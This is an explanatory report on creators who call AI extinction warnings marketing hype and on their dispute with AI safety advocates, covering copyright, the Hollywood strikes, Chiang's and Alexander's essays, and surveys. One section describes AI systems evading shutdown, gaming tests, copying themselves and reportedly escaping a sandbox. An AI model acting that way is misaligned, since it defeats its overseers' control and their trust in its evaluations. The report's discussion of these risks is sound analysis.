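# Creators who see AI extinction warnings as industry hype, and their conflict with AI safety advocates

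## Creators, AI safety advocates and what each says about AI

Many artists, writers and performers say that generative AI, software that produces text, images, music or video on request, is overhyped and was built from their work without permission. They also say that warnings of human extinction help to sell it. AI safety advocates say that the technology is powerful and improving fast, and that people could lose control of it and die as a result.

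On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and added, "This is not a marketing stunt" (The Washington Times, 2026). A month later, the freelance writer Jones (2026) described such predictions in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* as "self-promotion masquerading as self-criticism" and suggested that people might see them as a way to hide everyday harms such as copyright theft.

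In this report, "creators" are people who make art, writing, music, film or performance for a living, along with their unions and associations. People who make online videos are called "video creators". AI safety advocates are researchers and campaigners whose main concern is catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Many worry most about superintelligence, AI that exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. An extinction warning is a public statement that AI could wipe out humanity.

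Critics make two complaints about AI extinction warnings. The marketing argument is that the warnings serve to sell AI or attract investment in it. The distraction argument is that they draw attention away from harm AI is already doing. Richard Seymour makes both in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). The two arguments need separate evidence, because a sincere warning could still distract from other subjects.

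### How a model learns from existing works

A generative model is a neural network, a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a request, into an output, such as a paragraph or a picture. Billions of numbers, called weights, determine the output. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) explains how developers set them. The weights start as random numbers, so the model produces gibberish at first. Developers then give it an example, measure how far its output is from the right answer, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this with an enormous number of examples.

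Text models learn to predict the next word. The Copyright Office gives the example of a passage from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". Training raises the probability that the model assigns to "people" after "There are few", and does the same for each word that follows in the passage. (Models actually process tokens, which are numbers that stand for words or pieces of words.) To write something, the model picks a probable next token, adds it to the text, and repeats. For many image models, developers add random noise to captioned pictures and train the model to predict the noise so that it can be removed. The trained model can then turn pure noise into a new picture that fits a caption.

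Training AI models takes a great many works. The makers of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, told the Copyright Office they had trained it on a filtered set of two billion captioned images. In 2022, Google researchers described a language model trained on more than two billion documents, including four million books. Developers want a model to learn patterns that apply to new cases, but sometimes it also memorises training text, meaning it stores the text closely enough to reproduce it. How often this happens matters a good deal to the charge of plagiarism, and researchers can measure it.

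Creators object to AI over consent, pay and replacement. The Copyright Office covered all three when it described creators' fear of having whole bodies of work taken by developers and "used against their will to produce content that competes with them". The artist David O'Reilly raised the first two in a post quoted in Vice's *Artists Are Revolting Against AI Art on ArtStation*. He wrote that paying for the image generator DALL-E benefits "a tech company on the back of a century of human effort", and that the people who made that effort "never asked to be included". On replacement, Henerson (2026) recalls that Hollywood studios were already looking for ways to pile more work onto fewer writers when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The complaints about consent and pay apply however good or bad the model is, but the fear of replacement depends on clients finding the output good enough, or cheap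 enough, to use.

Researchers at Cornell trained an image model on about 70 million pictures whose owners had released them under Creative Commons licences, which grant permission in advance. They reported performance comparable to Stable Diffusion 2 using less than 3% as much data. This is some evidence, at least for pictures, against the usual objection to requiring consent, which is that nobody could license so many works and that a duty to do so would stifle the technology. The result does not settle what a leading language model would need.

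### Why safety advocates think people could lose control

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". The argument that this could happen begins with the training process. Developers adjust a model's weights until its outputs score well, rather than writing its aims into it line by line. The result is a system that is good at scoring well, which may not be quite what they wanted. Safety researchers call such a gap misalignment. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known illustration is a machine with the single goal of making paperclips, which turns everything within reach into paperclips because its goal sets no limit on how many to make.

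In a weak system, a gap like that is a bug that somebody fixes. Safety advocates worry about a system that plans better than its overseers and can act on its own, by running code, spending money or writing to people. Nearly any goal is easier to reach if the system keeps running and has more resources, so shutdown or retraining would get in the way. A capable enough planner would find ways to avoid them, for instance by behaving well during tests or copying itself to other computers. The argument assumes that the system has fairly stable goals, that it is very capable, and that its developers fail to notice the problem in time, but not that it is conscious or hates people. People dispute all three assumptions.

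The Singapore researchers therefore separate what systems can do to undermine control from how often, and why, they do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss dangerous abilities. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, writes that two OpenAI models reportedly escaped a sandbox, a sealed environment for testing, in the summer of 2026. Both findings make it harder to assume that testers would catch a system that tried to hold power against people, though neither shows that a system would try.

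Loss of control could happen in ways other than a machine takeover. The Singapore researchers point out that people might deliberately release a highly autonomous system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI disrupts society badly enough, and criticizes much of the literature for never defining "control".

### AI safety and AI ethics

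AI ethics critics, another group, are closer to creators. They are scholars and writers whose main concern is harm AI does now, such as biased decisions, exploited workers and the taking of data, and they often doubt claims about the technology's power. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to Bostrom, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They trace AI ethics to critical theory and the social study of science and technology. If a hiring program keeps rejecting qualified women, a safety researcher will tend to see a badly specified objective, while an ethics scholar will see an old inequality that an institution has automated.

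Arguably, the two sides disagree most about how likely AI is to become uncontrollable. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports that people on the safety side generally expect it to become possible, if development continues, to build autonomous agents that nobody can control. People on the ethics side put the chance of that in the foreseeable future at negligible or nil. Quarrels over urgency, funding and good faith follow from this disagreement. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is close to impossible will naturally wonder what a person who keeps predicting it stands to gain.

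Bristow and colleagues also insist that the two camps are partly caricatures. Neither trusts technology companies to police themselves, and both support many of the same rules. Critics also object to reserving the word "safety" for extinction, since a biased police system is a safety matter for the people it targets. Still, Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. They sorted papers by keywords, and by that method about half of the researchers with two or more papers had work matching both fields, so the subject matter is less divided than the 83.1% figure suggests.

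Creators who attack extinction warnings usually draw on the ethics critics. Jones begins with "Don't believe the criti-hype", using a scholar's term for criticism that spreads a technology's inflated claims. The ethics critics were also quick to list the taking of artists' work among AI's harms, as their reply to the 2023 pause letter shows.

### From ArtStation to the warnings of 2026

In early December 2022, AI-generated pictures began to appear on the front page of ArtStation, a site where game and film artists show their portfolios. On Tuesday 13 December (dated partly from PetaPixel's *Artists Stage Mass Online Protest Against AI Image Generators*, 2022), users started filling the site with copies of one image, a red "no" sign over the letters "AI". Alexander Nanitchkov had drawn it, and the illustrator Nicholas Kole started the protest by reposting it and inviting others to join. Kole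 wanted a clear policy against AI images on the site. Some artists wanted an outright ban, while others wanted only labels.

Moderators removed the protest images, and users posted more. By 16 December ArtStation had added a "NoAI" tag that artists could put on work to indicate that AI developers should not use it. Artnet News' *Independent Artists Are Fighting Back Against A.I. Image Generators* reports that the tag did not satisfy artists, because untagged work remained available by default and they had to tag their pictures one at a time.

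Three months later, the Future of Life Institute released the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, on 28 March. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Early signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, and Elon Musk, and 31,810 people eventually signed. They asked whether society should "risk loss of control of our civilization" and whether it should automate away all jobs, "including the fulfilling ones". They also called for outside audits, watermarks on synthetic media and liability for harm, but did not mention copyright or artists' consent.

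The letter's first reference was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper critical of large language models. Its authors objected within days. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarking, but found these "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype". They wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data, and said "the artists seeing their work stolen for corporate profit" should be among those with a say.

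On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It does not call for any particular law. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Bengio and his fellow pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as signatories, together with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Those executives' signatures were an obvious target for the argument that extinction warnings are marketing. In Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*, Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, an AI ethics organisation, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, answered that it would be reckless to ignore present harms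 or to focus only on them.

Hollywood's screenwriters had by then been on strike for four weeks. AI was one dispute among many, most of them about pay and staffing. According to *What We Won*, a summary by the Writers Guild of America, the union had demanded that AI neither write nor rewrite scripts, that it not serve as source material, and that nobody train AI on members' work. The studios offered annual meetings about technology. After 148 days, the writers won a contract under which AI does not count as a writer, and companies cannot make writers use it and must disclose any AI material they give them. The union did not win a ban on training, but it reserved the right to argue that existing rules forbid it. Even late in the strike, the studios had refused to write rules on training, as Bloomberg Law's *Screenwriters Say Studios' Offer on AI Doesn't Go Far Enough* (2023) reported.

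Actors struck from July to November 2023. The Authors Guild says studios wanted to scan background performers, pay them for half a day and use the copy for any purpose. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, demanded informed consent and fair pay for such digital replicas. The actors' and writers' unions both signed new contracts in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that under the actors' contract, producers may use an AI performer only if it brings "significant additional value" over a live one. The writers fared worse on AI training. Italy Meets Hollywood's *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (2026) notes that studios must tell the writers' guild when they license scripts for this purpose but need not pay the writers.

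The newest wave of extinction warnings came largely from inside AI companies. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI firms asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Coxon's post followed in September and drew over 150 million views within two days, though Forlini (2026) complained that it did not say what anyone should do. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, supported the post and gave a personal estimate of more than a 10% chance of extinction within a decade. Lichtenberg points out that senior researchers had been giving similar warnings to far smaller audiences since 2023, and that audience size is not evidence that a warning is true.

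Creators disagree among themselves about AI, and so do safety advocates. Some creators fear superintelligence, and Gizmodo reported that Coxon's warning badly frightened the musician Sheryl Crow. Other creators welcome AI tools. In 2022, Vice named the Russo brothers, who directed several Marvel films, among the enthusiasts. Some safety advocates like AI art. Emad Mostaque, who signed the extinction statement, was then running Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion.

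## What creators have said and what surveys of them show

Creators who attack AI usually make one or more of four claims: that AI is theft, that its output is worthless, that companies exaggerate its power for profit, and that talk of extinction hides the harm it does now. Many speakers combine these claims, so it is easy to assume that someone who has made two of them believes all four. But none of the claims implies the others. A company could take artists' work without permission and still build something powerful with it. It could also oversell today's chatbot while its staff sincerely fear what a later one might do.

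### Vince Gilligan in 2023 and 2025

Vince Gilligan, who created the television series *Breaking Bad*, called ChatGPT a "plagiarism machine" in a 2023 interview with Variety. The remarks were among his first public comments after the writers' strike, according to Erskine in *Breaking Bad creator Vince Gilligan calls AI a 'plagiarism machine'*. The Daily Wire's *'Breaking Bad' Creator Vince Gilligan Calls AI Technology 'A Plagiarism Machine'* quotes them at length, and they are less one-sided than that phrase.

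Gilligan said that ChatGPT had at first "scared the living hell out of me" and that he had thought people were "done for as a race". He did not mean that machines would exterminate anyone, as in the *Terminator* films. He meant a world that hands creativity over to machines and leaves him without a job. Then the fear gave way to annoyance. ChatGPT, he decided, knows what it is writing the way a toaster knows it is making toast. He called it "a marvel of marketing", which billionaires were selling as a momentous change in order to become trillionaires. He expected it to be useful for legal briefs and did not expect it to take over from writers of fiction. But he limited the verdict to AI "in its current form", and said there might later be "a moment of singularity where it actually becomes a threat". (The singularity is a hoped-for or feared point at which AI surpasses people and progress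 escapes their control.)

Two years later Gilligan was harsher. He told Variety that he hated AI, that there was "a very high possibility" the whole business was nonsense, and that its owners were "selling a bag of vapor". The credits of his series *Pluribus*, which began on Apple TV in November 2025, include the line "This show was made by humans". The A.V. Club's *Vince Gilligan includes "This show was made by humans" disclaimer* describes the series as one of the first studio projects the publication knew of to disavow AI outright.

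In the same interview, Gilligan wondered what would happen if AI turned out to be more than vapour. If companies ever made a conscious AI, he said, people would have to talk about slavery again, because the owners would make money from a sentient being against its will. Gizmodo's *'Pluribus' May Not Be About AI, But Vince Gilligan Hates It Regardless* quotes him as saying "a true singularity that has its own soul". Variety's text has "sentience" instead of "singularity", which makes more sense because a singularity is an event. The advanced AI that Gilligan imagined in 2025 was a victim, and he did not discuss whether it might kill anyone. He was less certain in a comment to Deadline, quoted in SlashFilm's *Why Pluribus Creator Vince Gilligan Included An Anti-AI Message*, that he could not see how AI would improve the world, "but maybe it will, because I'm wrong more than I'm right".

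Gilligan therefore makes three of the four claims: theft, worthless output and exaggeration for profit. He calls the chatbot and its supposed intelligence a marvel of marketing. He does not describe extinction warnings as advertising in either set of remarks, so quoting him in support of the marketing argument stretches his words.

### What creators mean by theft

The artist Molly Crabapple told the television programme *60 Minutes* that generative AI is "the greatest art heist in history". Art thieves normally take one to three paintings from a museum, she said, while AI companies "stole billions and billions of images". The number is reasonable, given the size of Stable Diffusion's training set. Bonner (2026), in *Changing the Conversation on Art + AI*, takes the accusation of theft seriously but points out that theft is a legal term, so a useful argument has to start with what it means.

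Bonner has a point about the law. Copying a picture leaves the owner with the original, and the usual legal question is whether the copying infringed copyright. But Crabapple is making a moral complaint. Even if courts found the copying lawful, companies would still have taken artists' work without asking and would still be profiting from it.

The novelist Chuck Wendig makes the same complaint in a post of 1 April 2024 on his blog, Terribleminds. He writes that developers built generative AI "entirely on stolen work", and he is careful to blame the developers, not the software. The author Sarah Kendzior (2026) reports finding an AI-generated "biography" of her on sale under the name of a person who does not exist. It was her own book, *The Last American Road Trip*, copied almost word for word. She then received an email from a non-existent AI publicist, addressed to the non-existent author,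 offering to promote the biography.

Crabapple and Wendig object to the material developers used to train models, while Kendzior objects to text that somebody produced with one. The phrase "plagiarism machine" covers both complaints, which is partly why arguments about it remain unresolved. Kendzior's case does not show that a model had memorised her book, since somebody could have pasted the text into a chatbot and asked for a light rewrite. Testing how often models copy cannot settle whether developers should have asked permission.

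A creator can also be hostile to AI companies without making the theft claim. The novelist Cory Doctorow is as scornful of the industry as Wendig is, but he has argued against extending copyright to cover AI training. He says studios and publishers have most of the bargaining power, so they would make artists sign away the new right and then license the work for training.

### Is the output worthless?

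Wendig says of AI writing, "It sucks". He argues that a language model produces text that looks like an article but is filled with made-up content, because developers built it to sound plausible rather than to be accurate. He also says it cannot hold a long work together. In a good story, a gun that appears early goes off later, and themes and motives come back changed, but a program that guesses the next word does not understand why the gun was there.

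Wendig anticipates the reply that the software will improve. He answers that he has a "gut feeling" that it faces some very hard limits, at least in writing, because it does not think. He is honest that this is a hunch, but it has not held up well, since models have become much better at long and complicated work since April 2024. He could still be wrong about coherence and right that they can't write a novel worth reading.

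Other creators hold a version of the claim that improvements in software could not disprove. Rhea Seehorn, the star of *Pluribus*, told Variety that even if a computer could convince viewers they were seeing thick brushwork, a painting moves people because of the human experience that went into it. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang makes a similar argument in *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem*, an interview by Crockett (2025). An enthusiast had asked him whether, supposing AI could make better art than people, society should reject it merely to protect artists' jobs. Chiang rejected the premise because he does not think it means anything to call one work better art than another without considering how somebody made it, whereas nobody cares which wrench was used to tighten a bolt.

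If Chiang and Seehorn are right, even a perfect imitation of a great painting would lack what matters, so their argument has no bearing on how capable AI is at other things. A system could fail Chiang's standard for art and still be very good at finding flaws in a bank's software. Extinction warnings concern abilities of that kind, so a creator can think AI art is empty and believe the warnings without contradiction.

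Chiang also told Crockett that language models' basic design makes them incapable of actual reasoning, and that more data and computing power were bringing smaller and smaller gains. Progress since January 2025 is evidence against these factual claims. He was more generous about style, calling it "genuinely amazing" that a statistical model can rephrase something in any kind of prose.

### Exaggeration as a way to cut pay

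Exaggerated claims about AI can lower writers' pay even when the product is poor. In Wendig's account, a studio tells a writer that its AI has already produced the script, and that it will pay less because only some tidying up remains. The job is actually harder than writing from scratch, because the writer has to turn a bad idea and a worse draft into a film. Wendig expects companies to conclude eventually that people do the work better, but he says that by then they will have got the cheaper writers they wanted. He calls the myth of AI's "magic and potency" a cudgel. Doctorow has made much the same argument about other trades, saying that an AI that cannot do someone's job still threatens that person if a salesman can persuade the boss that it can.

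This is a good point about bargaining. It explains why a creator might insist that AI is useness and also fear it, which can look confused from outside. But Wendig doesn't mention extinction warnings in his post. He is writing about executives who promise too much, and they don't need to warn of extinction to promise a machine that can write films.

Creators also worry that they feed the exaggeration themselves. Charlie Jane Anders, in *A.I. Stories in the Age of AI Hype* (2026), complains that Silicon Valley draws on science fiction for its publicity. When a novelist invents a machine with thoughts and feelings, Anders says, readers assume the story is about ChatGPT, and the fiction helps persuade them that companies are close to building one. When Anders asked what to do, Chiang answered that no writer can guarantee being understood, and suggested setting such stories in the distant future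 or in an invented world. An author could also write about an AI whose solutions to climate change are all terrible.

In the same conversation, published on 30 October 2026, Chiang said it was "very easy to see how A.I. helps capital against labor" and very hard to see how it could help labour against capital. He pointed out that the industry's boosters call AI a mere tool, like a hammer, while promising that it will transform society as no hammer could. Critics also have to decide why AI helps employers. It may do so only because workers believe the sales talk, in which case better information would do a lot to protect them. But if AI helps employers because it really does the work, then it is powerful, and the claim of exaggeration is much weaker. Both explanations may be true in different trades, so how worried a creator should be depends on which applies to their own.

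### Ted Chiang on the fear of superintelligence

Chiang's views on extinction go back further than ChatGPT. In December 2017 he published an essay on BuzzFeed that critics of extinction warnings still echo. Chiang, in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, starts from an example that Elon Musk had given to Vanity Fair. An AI has the job of picking strawberries. As it improves itself, it concludes that the best way to get more strawberries is to destroy civilisation and cover the Earth in strawberry fields. (This is Bostrom's paperclip machine with fruit.)

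Chiang writes that most people find the story absurd, but that many technologists believe it because they already live among companies that behave this way. A technology start-up, he says, pursues growth single-mindedly, ignores the damage and tries to destroy its competitors until it has a monopoly. He had once found it odd that the imagined AI could solve any problem yet could not stop and ask whether its plan was a good idea, as most adults do. He then concluded that corporations have the same defect. In his view, the people who run them are capable of insight, but the market does not reward them for using it.

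Chiang argues that when Silicon Valley imagines a superintelligence, it imagines unrestrained capitalism. Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017) quotes him as saying that Silicon Valley's leaders have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". He was far more concerned about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon than about a superintelligent AI waking up, which did not worry him.

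In extracts quoted in New Savanna's *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses* (2022), Chiang says that the doomsayers' fears "are probably genuine", but that this does not mean the threat is real. His view conflicts with the cynical form of the marketing argument, which treats the warnings as an insincere sales pitch. He sees them as an unconscious projection, which the person doing the projecting believes.

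He widened the argument in 2021, when he said on Ezra Klein's podcast that most fears about AI "are best understood as fears about capitalism". The website kottke.org reproduces the passage in *Ted Chiang*. He asked listeners to imagine a world run like a Scandinavian country, with universal health care, free college and perhaps a basic income. People would then worry much less about a new technology, because losing a job to it would not ruin them. In his view, employers' wish to cut costs threatens workers, and technology is only the means.

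This argument is persuasive about unemployment but much less so about loss of control. If a company built a system that nobody could shut down, Danes would be in as much danger as Americans, despite their free college. Chiang said "most" fears, which leaves room for exceptions, but he does not make one of superintelligence. In a New Yorker essay from the same period, he argued directly against an "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI programs will endlessly design better versions of themselves. University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* quotes his conclusion that the idea becomes less plausible the more closely one examines its assumptions. A sceptic about extinction needs this kind of argument because it concerns what machines can do, not who is afraid of them.

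In his 2025 interview with Crockett, Chiang also doubts that "the alignment problem", the usual name for the task of preventing misalignment, refers to anything new. He imagines that somebody solves it and builds an AI that does exactly what its owner asks, and he questions whether anyone would want ExxonMobil to have it. If the AI instead did what is best for the world whatever its owner asked, he says, neither ExxonMobil nor any other corporation would buy it.

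The example shows that obedient AI would not be enough to make the world safe. Many safety researchers agree. The Singapore Consensus, for instance, warns about people who deliberately release dangerous systems. But the example does not show that obedience is easy to achieve or that it is unnecessary, since an oil company with an AI it cannot control might be worse than one with an AI it can.

### Scott Alexander's reply

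Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who takes AI risk seriously, answered Chiang's BuzzFeed essay in 2018 on his blog, Slate Star Codex. *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* praises Chiang's fiction but makes three objections to his reasoning.

Alexander agrees that corporations resemble the feared AI, but says the resemblance supports the fear. Both are optimisers, meaning processes that push relentlessly towards one goal. People at Facebook know that users value their offline friendships, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. A superintelligence might likewise know what people value and not care. If one kind of optimiser already behaves badly for this reason, that is hardly a reason to expect another kind to behave well. Alexander compares Chiang to someone who notices that a fusion power plant would resemble a star and concludes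 that nobody will ever build one.

Alexander also criticizes the diagnosis of projection. As a psychiatrist, he says, he is slow to assume that patients are projecting, because amateurs use the idea to dismiss real concerns. For example, a patient who fears that her husband hates the children may have a husband who abuses them. He also argues that a determined writer can find a resemblance anywhere, and illustrates this with a mock proof that physicists invented black holes because star physicists suck up resources that should go to the humanities.

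Finally, he disputes the claim that the theory began among Silicon Valley's capitalists. It came from Bostrom, at Oxford, and from Yudkowsky. The philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before the technology billionaires did. Even if the billionaires are projecting, that doesn't explain why the philosophers agreed with them.

Alexander is right that Chiang did not give good reasons to dismiss the danger. The origin of a belief does not settle whether it is true, and the history Alexander gives further weakens Chiang's psychological explanation. Some of Alexander's readers objected in the comments that Chiang was writing about capitalism and only used AI as a lens. They are right about the essay's main interest, but Chiang also said that the fears do not necessarily reflect a real threat and that he did not share them, so it was fair to ask for his reasons.

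Alexander's reply also has a gap, because it doesn't address Chiang's argument about AI itself. Alexander told a commenter that he would answer such an argument when Chiang made one, and the commenter pointed out that Chiang already had. Chiang had written that superintelligence is such a vague idea that it could take almost any form "with equal justification", from a kindly genie to a mathematician who only proves theorems. This raises the question of why anyone should assume the dangerous kind.

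The commenters gave the safety advocates' answer to Chiang. An AI that cared only about proving theorems would prove more of them with more computers and energy, and people would be in the way. This is the resource argument described earlier, applied to a goal that looks harmless. Another reader added that even if many AIs were harmless, people would still have to worry about a single dangerous one. Unlike Alexander's jokes about black holes, these replies address Chiang's point directly, but they rest on the same disputed assumptions as the wider case for loss of control.

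The science fiction writer Charles Stross compared companies to runaway machines at about the same time. According to one of Alexander's commenters, Stross calls corporations "slow AI" and studies their history to guess how computer-based AI will behave, without arguing that fears of it are absurd. The comparison alone therefore doesn't settle whether those fears are justified. Chiang took it as a reason to stop worrying about the machines, while another commenter took it as a reason to worry more, because the organisations most likely to build a superintelligence are companies whose chief aim is money.

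### Creators who discuss extinction warnings directly

The claim that talk of extinction hides present harm comes more from essayists and journalists than from novelists and screenwriters. Jones and Seymour both make it. Malik (2024), in *Fear of Democracy as Fear of Technology*, records that the Observer also made it in March 2024, when it ran an essay by the writer Kenan Malik under a headline with the words tech giants "are inciting existential fears to evade scrutiny". On his own site, Malik gave the essay a title that does not mention companies and described it as being about what lies beneath existential fears of AI.

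Crabapple comes close to making the distraction argument. Currier (2026) quotes from her Guardian essay of 12 April 2026, which lists the reasons to dislike generative AI: the water that data centres use, chatbots that encourage delusions and urge teenagers to kill themselves, and chief executives who brag that their products will eliminate huge amounts of work. She sees these harms happening now, or the executives themselves promise them, but in the quoted passage she does not say that warnings about the future are a trick to hide them.

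The novelist Stephen Marche rejects the extinction warnings but does not think AI's output is worthless. He has argued in the Guardian that no AI apocalypse is coming and that people should resist fear of the technology. He also uses it enthusiastically, and in 2023 he published a novella, *Death of an Author*, that he produced largely with AI programs.

Some creators take the danger seriously. Bill McKibben published *Enough*, a warning about AI, robotics and human genetic engineering, two decades before the current boom. He returned to the subject after the release of the new chatbots in *Regular Old Intelligence is Sufficient--Even Lovely*, where he called AI "the other possible apocalypse". He described it as related to the climate crisis, not a distraction from it, and his view carries some weight because he is best known for his books on climate change and has spent decades trying to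 draw attention to it. Sheryl Crow was alarmed by Coxon's post, and some actors, writers and musicians have signed letters about superintelligence.

### What surveys can and cannot add

Quotations are a poor guide to how many creators hold a view. Journalists look for famous people with strong opinions, while surveys include less famous creators. A phrase like "plagiarism machine" is also quoted more widely than a novelist's mixed feelings would be.

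A survey of 378 professional visual artists, published in March 2026, found that 99% disliked generative AI and 85% never used it at work. If everyone answered both questions, at least 14% disliked it but sometimes used it at work. Some may have clients or employers who expect them to.

Other data look quite different. *When Algorithms Meet Artists*, a study of the public debate about AI art, reanalysed survey answers in which about 61% of artists saw AI as a threat to art workers, yet 46% saw it as a positive development. Those figures total more than 100%, so some artists must have given both answers, again assuming that the same people answered both questions. The two answers are compatible, since an illustrator can think that a tool is good for art but bad for illustrators.

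The two surveys differ partly because of their wording. Asking people whether something is a positive development, rather than whether they like it, invites them to think about their whole field and not only their own reaction. But wording can hardly explain the whole gap, because few people who dislike a technology would call it a positive development. The surveys probably also reached different groups of artists. People who make their living selling pictures have more to lose than people who make art alongside another job. Artists who have seen commissions disappear may also have become more opposed since the earlier survey.

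Researchers generally rely on volunteers because nobody has a complete list of artists from which to draw a random sample. People with strong feelings are more likely to volunteer, and an appeal that spreads among artists who campaign against AI will find a lot of opponents. A figure as high as 99% is good evidence that dislike is intense and common among the professionals who answered, but it would be unwise to apply either that figure or the 46% to creators in general.

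Writers fall somewhere in between. Clementine Collett of the University of Cambridge surveyed 258 published novelists in the United Kingdom in 2025. She found that 51% thought it likely that AI would eventually replace their work entirely, and 39% said it had already reduced their income. A third used AI in their writing process, mostly for tasks such as looking up information. Many of these novelists evidently see the technology as more than hype, and their answers are hard to reconcile with the claim that AI's output is worthless. A novelist could still believe that claim and expect publishers to replace good books with bad ones because bad ones are cheaper, which is roughly what Wendig predicts.

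No published survey appears to have asked creators directly about extinction warnings. The claim that many of them see the warnings as marketing therefore rests on individual remarks, and some of the best known, including Gilligan's, are about the selling of chatbots. A useful survey would have to ask separately whether AI could cause a catastrophe, whether the people who warn of one believe what they say, and whether the warnings help AI companies. In his 2017 essay, Chiang doubts that AI could cause a catastrophe but says the people who warn of one "probably" believe it. A survey that asked only whether the warnings are "hype" would group him with people who think they are a lie.

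## The argument that extinction warnings are advertising

The marketing argument is strongest when it accuses nobody of lying. It then has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A product that could end the world must be enormously powerful.
2. A reputation for power attracts customers, investors and deference from governments.
3. So a warning that AI could end the world pays off for the companies that make AI, whatever the person who gives it believes.

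The communication scholar Serazio (2026) expresses the reasoning as a joke in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*: "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails." Most critics who call extinction warnings advertising rely on some version of this reasoning, but they disagree about who is advertising and whether those people know they are doing it.

### From criti-hype to the sales pitch

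In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", a definition quoted in Seymour's essay in Jacobin. In the documentary *The Social Dilemma*, for example, the campaigner Tristan Harris says that designers' decisions will give two billion people thoughts they did not intend to have. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* recalls Vinsel's objection that Harris offered no evidence that designers can do this. Harris was attacking social media companies, but his claim that they have this power would appeal to advertisers. UMBAU's *Don’t Believe the (Criti)-hype* applies the word to newspapers that repeated the 2023 pause letter's claims without questioning them.

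The journalist Brian Merchant made a similar charge against OpenAI in the Los Angeles Times' *Afraid of AI?* (2023), published the week of that letter. Merchant asked why Sam Altman, the company's head, kept telling the public that he was a little scared of his own product, and answered that fear was good for sales. He argued that it made curious people want to try ChatGPT and also helped sell to businesses, which he expected to supply most of OpenAI's income. He cited the historian David Noble, who found that managers in the 1970s and 1980s automated their factories largely because they feared falling behind competitors.

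Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about technology panics, repeated Merchant's argument in Techdirt that April under the slogan "The paranoia is the marketing", and added that the warnings were also aimed at future employees and investors. She also accused campaigners such as Yudkowsky of making a business out of panic. This accusation is separate because Yudkowsky has no chatbot to sell. If he profits from fear, he does so through donations and attention, so OpenAI's sales figures are irrelevant to the accusation against him.

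In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna say that company laboratories publish "junk science" about how intelligent their models are, and that "AI doomers" then cite it. On this account, the companies produce the hype and the safety advocates spread it, which is close to what Vinsel meant.

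In September 2026, Seymour explained why people would keep building something that they think might kill everyone. He says the danger is their justification, because if conscientious people don't build AI, reckless ones will. This fear helped to justify founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to Google's DeepMind.

The word "criti-hype" refers to spreading inflated claims, so to show that a warning is criti-hype, a critic must first show that it is exaggerated. A critic who uses the word as proof that the danger is unreal is assuming what they need to prove.

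### Does a warning of extinction pay?

A product can be dangerous without being powerful. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* points out that a flawed and fairly stupid system could kill millions of people if somebody connected it to nuclear weapons. A warning about that kind of system would be a poor advertisement for it. But Coxon and others warn about superintelligence, which would be powerful by definition, so the first premise holds for their warnings.

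Superintelligence is not for sale, so Serazio's joke works only if people transfer their awe of that future system to the chatbot they can buy now, and many don't. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that Americans who hear that today's AI will transform their lives often look at their own experience "and wonder what the fuss is about".

The premise that power attracts money is more plausible, but Merchant's evidence for it concerns a fear other than extinction. A manager who thinks competitors will replace half their staff with AI has a reason to buy it, but the belief that AI will kill everyone gives no such reason. Olson (2026), in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch", but also notes that by April 2026 Altman and other executives had mostly switched from talking about extinction to talking about lost jobs. Noble's history suggests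 that talking about lost jobs would help them sell software, if that was their aim.

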